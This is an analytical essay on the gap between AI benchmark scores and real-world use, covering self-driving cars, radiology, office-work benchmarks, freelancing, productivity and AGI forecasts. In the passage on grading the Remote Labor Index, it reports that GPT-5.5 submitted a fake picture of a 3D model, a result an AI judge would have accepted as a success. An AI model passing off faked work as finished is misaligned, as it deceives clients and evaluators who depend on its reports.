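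On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. The company said the Highway 101 incident had involved no injuries or collisions (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Paoletto, 2026).

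Construction zones also made Delphi's drivers take the wheel in 2015, and the minivan had failed on unmarked new pavement in 1995. Work zones are an example of the long tail because each has its own arrangement of cones, signs and workers. A car that has driven through thousands of them can still misread the next one.

### How much of the delay came from rare events

Before 2007 the delay was mainly technical. DARPA provided the courses and the prize money, but in 2004 the vehicles still couldn't get far. After 2007, the effects of rare events, law, cost and safety standards are hard to separate because they depend on one another. For example, California's ban was a legal decision, but the state made it because the cars kept failing in a particular situation.

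Safety standards add a further delay, even when a car makes no mistakes. In the United States, a little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below one death per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would need 60 years. Waymo would need a little over two years at its current mileage in California. A company therefore has to expand in stages, because it needs a larger fleet to gather the evidence that further expansion is safe.

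The need for legal permission has also held Waymo back. It had carried passengers in California for years before regulators approved its expansion into Sacramento and San Diego in August 2026. Cost matters too, because 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the state last quarter carried no passenger. Hubbard suggests that the company may have added cars faster than it found customers, or may be preparing for new areas.

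Waymo's cars are already much safer than human drivers on surface streets, so law, cost and mapping now seem to limit the company there more than rare events do. On freeways, rare events are still the main obstacle. Waymo tested on freeways for years before admitting the public, yet it had to stop freeway rides twice within a year of opening them.

Driving took about 30 years to go from a score of 98% to ordinary use, and the service still covers only certain cities. It is a strong example of a long gap between the two, but a poor guide to how long other fields will take, because a mistake at 65 miles an hour can kill someone and the minivan's 98% was for a much smaller task than the one people cared about.

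### Radiology after Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was completely obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years.

An early result seemed to support him. In November 2017, a team at Stanford reported that its neural network CheXNet detected pneumonia in chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. The network scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Both scores are low on a scale that goes up to 1, partly because the radiologists often disagreed about which patients had pneumonia. The test covered one disease and one view of the chest, and neither the network nor the radiologists were given the patients' medical histories.

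AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades public predictions about AI, reports that the number of radiologists in the United States rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Radiologists were still in short supply in 2025. The site marks Hinton's forecast as missed.

That grade applies if the forecast was a claim about jobs. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was clearly bad, because hospitals kept needing more of them. His prediction about accuracy is harder to grade. AI matched or beat radiologists on some narrow tests within five years, so employment figures alone aren't evidence that the prediction was wrong. His mistake was to assume that AI could replace radiologists once it read images better than they did. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, compare it with earlier ones, carry out procedures and talk to other doctors, and none of the image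 benchmarks measured that.

### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence that AI helps in radiology comes from a randomized trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (The Lancet, January 2026).

In the standard arm of the trial, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other arm, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores.

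Radiologists who used the AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the standard pairs, and they raised no more false alarms. In the interim results, reading work had already fallen by 44%, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer. Where two people normally read every image, this means about 112 readings per 100 women instead of 200.

Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, although a difference that size could be due to chance. Taken at face value, these percentages imply that screening found about 29% more cancers in the AI arm. Finding a cancer earlier often helps, but some of the additional cancers may have been growing too slowly to ever harm the patient. Researchers have to follow women for years to find out how many.

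This trial avoids most of the problems with the earlier image benchmarks because it measured what happened to patients in an ordinary screening program, and radiologists used the AI instead of being compared with it. It also shows how AI can do a large part of a task without eliminating the job. If a clinic is short of radiologists, a 44% cut in one kind of reading gives them time to catch up on other work.

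These results came more than eight years after CheXNet. Some of that time went on building better systems, but much of it went on recruiting the women and waiting to see which of them developed cancer, a wait that a more capable AI wouldn't have shortened.

### Two benchmarks for office work

OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, in September 2025. Its 1,320 tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet, come from 44 occupations and take an experienced professional about seven hours on average. Experts compare the AI's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and judge whether one is better or the two are equally good. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties.

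The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI on whole freelance projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the benchmark has 240 projects across 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and game development. The developers got them from 358 freelancers on Upwork. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each result with a professional's paid work, and the AI succeeds only if a reasonable client would accept its version as at least as good.

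| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, from 44 occupations | 240 projects, from 23 freelance fields |
| Time a person needs | About 7 hours on average | 28.9 hours on average; median 11.5 |
| Typical work | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, web applications |
| What counts as success | Winning or tying a blind comparison | Work that a paying client would accept |
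| GPT-5.5's score | 84.9% | 6.3% |

When GDPval launched, the best model scored 47.6%. OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April. AI has clearly passed the test, since a score above 50% means experts rated its work at least as good as a professional's more often than not. The test is probably also close to saturation. Human graders agreed with one another on only about 71% of comparisons, so even a slightly better system will lose some by chance.

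On RLI, the best score was 2.5% in October 2025 and only 4.17% in spring 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 held the record. In July, The Decoder reported that Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026) treated the jump as a significant improvement in AI's ability to automate freelance projects. These are the newest published scores, and they exclude stronger models released since.

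### Why the same model scores 85% and 6%

Much of the difference comes from the kind of work. AI is very good at text and spreadsheets, which make up much of GDPval, and worse at visual work, which makes up much of RLI. Project length seems to matter less. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the July results, notes that AI did not do systematically worse on RLI projects that took people longer, although that pattern is strong in programming.

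The grading method also affects the scores. An AI whose work is always slightly worse than the professional's might still win or tie 40% of comparisons on GDPval, because graders have different tastes and often can't decide which work is better, but it would fail almost every project on RLI. A small improvement could then let it pass most of them, so a low score on RLI doesn't necessarily mean that the AI needs to improve a lot.

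RLI is also hard to grade automatically. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI judges, the judges inflated Opus 4.8's score by a factor of about two and a half and GPT-5.5's by almost three, which would have put both models at around 20%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of a 3D model. A grader could detect this only by opening the model itself, and a benchmark that used AI judges would have counted the project as a success.

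Fable 5 had some advantages over earlier systems. A second AI agent checked its work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 also had a spending limit of $150 per project, while the other models had a limit of $50. Evaluators ran it on only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the test, but it would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed the other 22.

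The projects cost an average of about $600 when people did them. If an AI spends its full $150 on every attempt and succeeds 16.1% of the time, each acceptable result costs about $930, not counting the cost of checking the failures. The cost would be lower if the AI often stopped early or succeeded more often. At a 50% success rate, it would be $300 even if the AI spent the full $150 each time.

Neither benchmark tests a whole job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful as scores on both improve, but they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. High scores would therefore not show that AI can replace a profession. A freelancer also has to find clients, work out what they want and deal with them when they change their minds.

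### What happened to freelancers

RLI's projects came from Upwork, so the platform is a good place to check whether clients now give such work to AI. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that postings for entry-level projects fell 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% across the platform. In 2025, postings had fallen 32% for writing and 20% for translation. Upwork's managers said AI was mainly hurting contracts worth $500 or less. In *Automation is coming for the gig economy* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Sarah O'Connor calls 2026 a year of reckoning for platforms like Upwork, which specialize in well-defined projects.

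Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers through more than two million Upwork contracts from 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7%. AI probably didn't cause the whole decline, since a weak market for freelancers would also reduce postings. Freelancers' education, work history and ratings became less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rate became more useful. Clients may have concluded that a cheaper freelancer could do the work with AI's help.

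RLI may understate AI's effect on freelance work because it doesn't count work that clients do themselves with a chatbot. For example, a client who needs five product descriptions could write them with a chatbot that can't complete an architect's commission.

Some kinds of work grew. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that projects involving AI had larger budgets and took more hours. Huxiu reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production grew 90% in a year while their average value fell 13%. Both can be true, because AI projects can be larger than other projects but smaller than they were a year earlier. OpenAI and Upwork have a commercial interest in showing that AI creates work.

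### More code without more software

If AI were already doing a large share of the economy's work, productivity should be rising quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year before, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026). That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years.

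This figure is compatible with a small productivity gain from AI but not a large one, as two hypothetical cases show. If workers used AI for a tenth of their hours and it saved a fifth of that time, output per hour would rise by about 2%. Over three years, that would add 0.7 points a year, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. If they used AI for half their hours and it saved half of that time, output per hour would rise by a third, or about 10% a year for three years.

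In October 2026, Ars Technica reported on a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more shipped software, even though programming is where large gains should appear first. Suppose a new feature takes 30 hours, with ten for deciding what to build, ten for writing the code and ten for reviewing and testing it. If an agent cuts the writing to one hour but produces so much code that reviewing and testing take 19, the feature still takes 30 hours. In the company records from Faros AI, review time similarly grew much faster than output.

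Even without the extra reviewing, the agent would only shorten the feature from 30 hours to 21 by cutting writing from ten hours to one, so a team could ship about 43% more features.

### The evidence that people find AI useful

Other figures are hard to explain unless AI is already very useful. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September that 1.2 billion people use its products every week. Many use the free version, so this doesn't show that they would pay much, but few people keep using a tool that never helps them.

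Businesses are paying for AI. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, Fortune, November 2026). Because spending grew twelvefold and customers can cancel, fear of falling behind is a less convincing explanation, though companies sometimes buy technology for that reason. At that rate, revenue comes to $68 billion a year, or about 0.2% of American output, so AI can be very valuable to its customers and still have little effect on national productivity.

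The leading laboratories rely on AI more than anyone. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, October 2026) takes the 90% figure from a securities filing, which also reports that the code contributed per engineer each day is over 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic clearly does not make 45 times as many products per engineer. Much of the new code probably goes into experiments and internal tools that would not have been worth an engineer's time before. This code has some value, but much less per line than the code people used to write.

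The share of code that AI writes is a better measure of capability than of productivity. A company would not run its own products on code from a system that couldn't program. By late 2026, the laboratories' own use of AI-written code was strong evidence that high scores on coding benchmarks had something to do with real programming, though it would have been reasonable to doubt this in 2025.

### What observation can and can't show

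Widespread use is good evidence that a system has some minimum level of ability, particularly when people pay for it repeatedly and can see the results, but limited use is much weaker evidence of an upper limit on its ability. A hospital may leave a good AI system unused because insurers won't pay for it, a court might hold the hospital responsible for the system's mistakes, or nobody has connected it to the patient records. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. If they are right, AI could become capable of most work years before this shows up in employment statistics.

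The three fields fit this view fairly well. Adoption has been slowest in driving and medical imaging, where mistakes can kill and regulators have to approve the system. It has been fastest in programming and small writing jobs, where anyone can try AI for a few dollars and discard a bad result. But language models are also best at programming and writing, so we can't use the comparison to separate the effect of barriers from that of ability.

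People can also adopt AI before it is good enough to be useful. The developers in METR's first trial kept using AI even though it slowed them down, and a company can require its staff to use a tool that doesn't help.

The most informative cases are those in which someone has every reason to use AI for a task, faces no legal or organizational barrier, and still pays a person to do it. Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030 and would presumably like to show that it already can. His statement that GPT-6 can't be his video editor is therefore better evidence of a limit to AI's abilities than the fact that 36,024 radiologists are still working.

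## How forecasts based on checklists and benchmarks have fared

Some forecasters have listed in advance what AI must do to count as AGI, then publicly ticked off the items. Two of these lists have existed long enough to have a track record. Alan Thompson's countdown to AGI has reached 99%, and a four-item checklist on the forecasting site Metaculus has arguably had one item left since 2025.

### A countdown that slowed near the end

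In *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, Thompson estimates how close AI is to doing everything an average person can do, including physical tasks. His estimate rose from 64% in December 2023 to 88% in December 2024, an average of two points a month. At that rate it would have reached 100% in June 2025, but it was 94% that month.

| Date | Countdown | What Thompson recorded with the new figure |
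|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 88% | OpenAI's o3 reasoning model |
| March 2025 | 92% | Gemini Robotics, a Google model that controls robots |
| April 2025 | 94% | A household robot working on its own in a home |
| September 2025 | 95% | Gemini Robotics 1.5 |
| November 2025 | 96% | A Google design for models that keep learning during use |
| January 2026 | 97% | Plans to put Google's AI into Boston Dynamics' robots |
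| July 2026 | 98% | Gemini Robotics 2 |
| September 2026 | 99% | A humanoid robot tidying up and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes |

The countdown gained five points in the 17 months from April 2025 to September 2026, about a seventh of its 2024 pace. Epoch AI's capability index kept rising at a steady rate over the same period, which casts doubt on the explanation that the last ten percent takes longest. Part of the slowdown comes from the scale, because with two points left, Thompson can't give more than two to any advance, however large. He gave Astra none because he was waiting for progress in other areas.

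Each step is also Thompson's own judgment. He added one point in March 2025 for an AI-written paper that passed peer review, but none in July for gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He moved the countdown to 97% when a partnership was announced, before the partners had shown any results. His page also gives more than one definition of AGI. One requires the performance of a median human, and another requires a machine as good as a human "in every aspect", which is far more demanding. When Mark Gubrud, who used the term AGI in 1997, declared in March 2026 that it had been achieved, Thompson recorded this but left his figure at 97%.

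The remaining 1% is mostly physical, though Thompson's notes are inconsistent about what it contains. In September he reserved it for doing multi-step assembly, such as putting together IKEA furniture, as reliably as an average person. In October he called learning without forgetting one of the last missing pieces, and in November he listed sensing temperature and texture as still open. He has already ticked furniture assembly for 2026 in his table of abilities.

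Furniture assembly might be solved soon. Epoch AI built three pieces of IKEA furniture with deliberate mistakes and asked models to find the errors in photographs or say what to do next. The best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to 80% for Astra ten months later. Assembling furniture is harder than checking it, and robots succeeded only 10% of the time in tests that involved fitting parts together to within a millimeter.

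If a robot assembles a dresser, the countdown will presumably reach 100%. Thompson doesn't require one machine to have all the abilities, so the total could combine a language model that writes software with a robot that folds towels. A forecaster who wants to know when AI can replace an office worker would learn little from the final percentage point. None of the six models that Hong tested on Epoch AI's own work met the standard for an employee, for reasons unrelated to physical dexterity.

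In September Thompson also argued that there was no longer any public text-only benchmark on which average people reliably beat the best AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had just scored 86.6% on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions, against a human baseline of 83.7%. That baseline came from nine people, so the three-point margin is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. He may still be right about public tests, but his claim doesn't cover text tasks for which nobody has built one.

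### Four tests, one of them an Atari game

In January 2020, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus users when a single AI system would first be able to do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by conversation
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd schemas
- reach the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
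- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play, using only the picture on the screen and the standard controls

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote in February 2026 that the game was the only item left. According to Blockchain News, he credited GPT-3 (2020) with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 (2023) with the SAT and GPT-4.5 (2025) with a weak form of the Turing test.

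All three dates are debatable. A different system had passed 90% on the original Winograd schemas before the question opened, but none had done so on the more robust WinoGrande set. Outsiders can't check how many SAT exams GPT-4 saw in training. The Turing test result is clearer. In an experiment at the University of California San Diego, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person.

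Montezuma's Revenge is hard to learn by trial and error because the player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring anything. Specialized programs eventually learned to play it, but the question also requires the system to learn within 100 hours and to be the same system that passes the other tests. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* gives these two requirements as the main reason the question stayed open. In 2020, GPT-3 could handle language and DeepMind's Agent57 could learn Atari games, but neither could do both. A bettor in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025*, a market on the betting site Manifold, cited the same two requirements as reasons for betting against it.

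Lack of interest has probably contributed too, since AI companies gain little by having a chatbot learn a 1984 game under these exact conditions. They have had models play other games, and according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June 2026 after about 50 hours. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Pokémon waits for the player's next move and the model's training data probably included text about the game.

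The forecasts on Metaculus moved later even as AI met more of the criteria. The Metaculus median was October 18, 2025 when a user opened the Manifold market. It had moved to April 19, 2027 by August 2025, and to October 17, 2027 by late October. Around the middle of 2026, the question was still unresolved on Metaculus, with a median of September 3, 2027 and the middle half of the forecast between September 2026 and November 2029.

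A harder question on the same site asks about a "general" AI system and has stricter criteria. Between October 2025 and mid-2026, its median forecast moved from June 2033 to November 2030, about two and a half years earlier, while the easier question's median moved only six weeks earlier. Forecasters had evidently become more optimistic about AI, but this hardly affected the easier question because by then its answer depended mostly on one game.

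### What one missing item shows

A checklist isn't complete until its last item is solved. Suppose a forecaster gives each of four items an 80% chance of being solved by some date. If the items are independent, the chance that all four are solved by then is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If one ability drives them all, it could be as high as 80%. Forecasters who think in terms of a general ability may therefore expect all the items to be solved at about the same time, and be surprised when an unusual one like Montezuma's Revenge takes longer.

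The missing item shows that no system has met the definition, but it is much weaker evidence about how capable AI is, because AI may be unable to do the task or nobody may have tried properly. If there is an 80% chance that some system could meet the Atari criterion by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance that someone would then test it under the right conditions, the chance of a public result is only 40%. The forecast would stay low until someone ran the test, however good the systems became.

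Some people reasonably decided not to wait for a system to meet all four Metaculus criteria before calling it AGI. The software designer and researcher Andy Matuschak called GPT-4 a "weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it did short intellectual tasks about as well as a well-educated teenager. Amnesia is a serious gap for most jobs, but none of the four criteria directly tests whether a system remembers what it did last week. A minor skill can therefore keep the list from being completed, and the system that finally completes it may still lack a much more important one.

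### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to grade than forecasts of AGI. For several years they were mostly too low.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict the best scores on several benchmarks. For June 2022 they expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 57.1% on MMLU, which has exam questions in many subjects. The actual best scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. The forecasters had not expected a MATH score of about 50% until 2025. But they overestimated progress on one benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers can handle images deliberately altered to fool them.

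The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the same pattern in forecasts from 2022. Domain experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) predicted the best scores that AI would reach by June 2025 on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. Both groups underestimated progress on all three. Experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the outcomes that occurred, and superforecasters had given them lower probabilities.

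The experts' forecasts were better than the word "underestimated" suggests. They gave one of the three outcomes a 43.5% chance, so it was hardly a surprise. If the benchmarks were independent, the chance of all three outcomes would be 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435, or 2.3%, and the forecasts would have been badly wrong. But scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. If one ability drove all three, the combined chance could be as high as 21.4%, and the three outcomes would count as one surprise rather than three.

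Even people who knew the subject well were too pessimistic. On June 15, 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao said AI would not reach gold-medal level at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Systems from OpenAI and Google reached that level the next month.

Forecasts for 2025 were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people made predictions for the end of that year.

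| Measure | At the end of 2024 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | about $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

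Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low, and one was too high. AI could hardly have reached the median forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified legitimately, because some of the benchmark's problems were flawed, as OpenAI later found. Some forecasters extrapolated the trend on RE-Bench past the theoretical maximum of about 1.8 without checking what the maximum was.

The survey is weak evidence that people in general had become good at such forecasts. It mostly attracted readers of a newsletter about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Their forecasts may have been accurate only because they were optimistic in a year of fast progress. They were also predicting one year ahead, while the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study had to predict three.

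### Cotra's predictions for 2025 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421. She reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and found that her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where o3 raised the best score from about 2% to 24% a week after she made her prediction. She forecast revenue of $17 billion, far below the actual $30.5 billion. These errors run against a common view that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate AI's usefulness.

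About half of the revenue miss may come from a bad starting figure. Cotra's forecast multiplied the survey's 2024 revenue rate of about $4.5 billion by 3.8. The true rate at the end of 2024 was probably nearer $6.4 billion, and the same multiple would have given $24 billion. The rest of the miss came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew 4.8-fold.

In January 2026 Cotra made new forecasts, predicting a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, a top score of 169 on Epoch AI's capability index, and combined revenue of $110 billion a year for the same three companies. By March she had called her software forecasts "much too conservative", and by the fall the best models could do tasks that take a person about a week. Her forecast for the index has held up far better, since on the current trend the top score will be about 170 at the start of 2027. Her revenue forecast is probably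 too low again, because Anthropic alone was bringing in revenue at a rate of $68 billion a year in the third quarter.

Cotra also listed ten tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of the five easier ones by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance of doing each of the five harder ones. Her verdicts as of August 13 are on Planned Obsolescence.

| Area | Easier task | In August | Harder task | In August |
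|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst on sale | Probably done | Make a text adventure as good as a classic | Not done |
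| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done in spirit |

Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead of schedule and logistics only on schedule. The two mathematics tasks have answers that someone can check, while the logistics task, planning a wedding, depends on caterers, relatives and a budget. She expects weak reliability and judgment to be a real problem there, and points out that a company would already be selling AI wedding planning if it worked.

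Even this list favors AI, because Cotra notes that she chose the tasks partly for being easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most work. The tasks were also difficult to grade. She delegated much of the grading to two AI models, which gave different answers about the birthday party. Fable's answer was that AI had probably organized one that nobody had documented, and Sol's was that it probably hadn't.

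### Benchmarks and gaps

Forecasters can still use benchmarks that leave out much of real work if they estimate how much is missing. The AI Futures Project did this for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research. One of its methods, "benchmarks and gaps", predicts when a superhuman coder will arrive, defined as an AI that can do the work of an AI company's best engineers faster and more cheaply.

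The method starts by forecasting when AI will saturate RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. The starting code for each problem scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1. Forecasters then list the ways real engineering is harder than RE-Bench and estimate how many months AI will need to close each gap. Real projects take longer, involve much larger codebases, and often give no quick signal of success. Engineers also work on several connected projects at once. The list ends with an allowance for difficulties that nobody has thought of. Finally, the model shortens the total because AI is expected to help speed up its own development.

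In an example with invented numbers, RE-Bench is saturated at the end of 2026. AI then needs 18 months to handle longer projects, four more for large bodies of code, six to work without quick feedback, and eight for everything else. These gaps total 36 months, so the superhuman coder arrives at the end of 2029. A three-month error in the saturation date moves that date by three months, while gaps twice as large as the forecaster thinks would delay it by three years. If AI doubles the pace of research, the 36 months shrink to 18 and the superhuman coder arrives in mid-2028.

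The gaps therefore matter more than the benchmark, but they have the least data behind them. Some are certainly real. METR's 2025 trial found that large projects and unwritten knowledge were among the reasons AI slowed programmers down, and Epoch AI makes a similar point about how clean RE-Bench's tasks are. But knowing that a gap is real isn't enough to estimate whether closing it will take six months or ten years.

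The pseudonymous critic titotal argued in 2025 that the growth curves behind the *AI 2027* forecasts had little support in theory or data. In one of them, each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, any number of doublings fits within 40 months, because 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … never exceeds 40. The forecast therefore gives an early date almost regardless of where AI starts. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* recalled a similar objection to an older forecasting model of Cotra's, that a complicated model can depend on one or two guessed numbers. In Cotra's model, the important guess turned out to be the rate of algorithmic progress.

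So far the benchmark half of the method has done well, and the rest is hard to evaluate. AI passed the expert baseline on RE-Bench in 2025 with a score of 1.13, although that result covers only five of the seven problems. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in its scenario. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would take 35 months and arrive in March 2028. The 65% figure may be a little low, because the group had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began.

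The group's later model used METR's time horizons instead of RE-Bench to predict when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) adds evidence from revenue and from how much AI speeds up development, and its dates are slightly earlier than before. This is a sensible response to the weakness of the gaps, since revenue and speed already reflect the effects of messy code and vague goals. Both measures also have problems. For example, a company's revenue can rise simply because it sells a useful tool to more people.

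A forecast from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, also reflects the gap between checkable tasks and other work. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher there raised their estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. The post predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will complete half of some software tasks that would take a person years, provided the results are easy to check and the tasks need few new ideas. The researcher must think the remaining gaps are large, since they expect AI to handle such long tasks but still put the chance of automation below a third.

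### Where forecasters disagree now

The Forecasting Research Institute's latest panel is among the most cautious. The institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. Both forecasts assume that it happens this century, which superforecasters gave an 80% chance.

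The same panel predicted when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. These dates already look late. If AI completes 40-hour tasks half the time, and its success rate falls with task length along the simple curve used earlier for METR's measure, it completes ten-hour tasks 80% of the time. If the curve is shallower, AI might reach 80% only on four-hour tasks, but at the current rate of doubling, that length would rise to eight hours in less than four months.

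The experts probably forecast the benchmark years too late, as similar groups did in 2022. It would be a mistake to move their date for the larger milestone forward by the same amount, because most of the wait in their forecast comes after the benchmark. They left 20 years between reliable success on eight-hour software tasks and AI beating excellent professionals in every office job. Reaching the benchmark three years early would bring the larger milestone forward by three years if they are right about that gap, but it could bring it forward by far more if they have misjudged the gap too.

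Dwarkesh Patel used to make a similar distinction. According to Epoch AI, he had written that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines expected, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines expected. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, he predicted that AI would match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

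The wave of solved mathematics problems was a major reason for the change. Those results are more persuasive than a benchmark score because nobody knew the answers in advance. But the new forecast also depends on progress carrying over from mathematics to AI research, and from there to everything else. Someone who accepts the mathematical results but doubts that progress will carry over in this way has no reason to adopt his date.

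Ege Erdil puts the least weight on benchmarks. He expects AI to be able to beat any game on the Steam store soon, but his median date for full automation is 2040. Epoch AI describes this as the main difference between him and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027* whose median date for AGI was around 2031 when they compared views. They disagree more about what benchmark scores mean than about how fast they will rise. Respondents to the 2025 survey were divided in the same way. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 scores about as accurately as those who expected it later, so the scores gave neither group much reason to change its mind.
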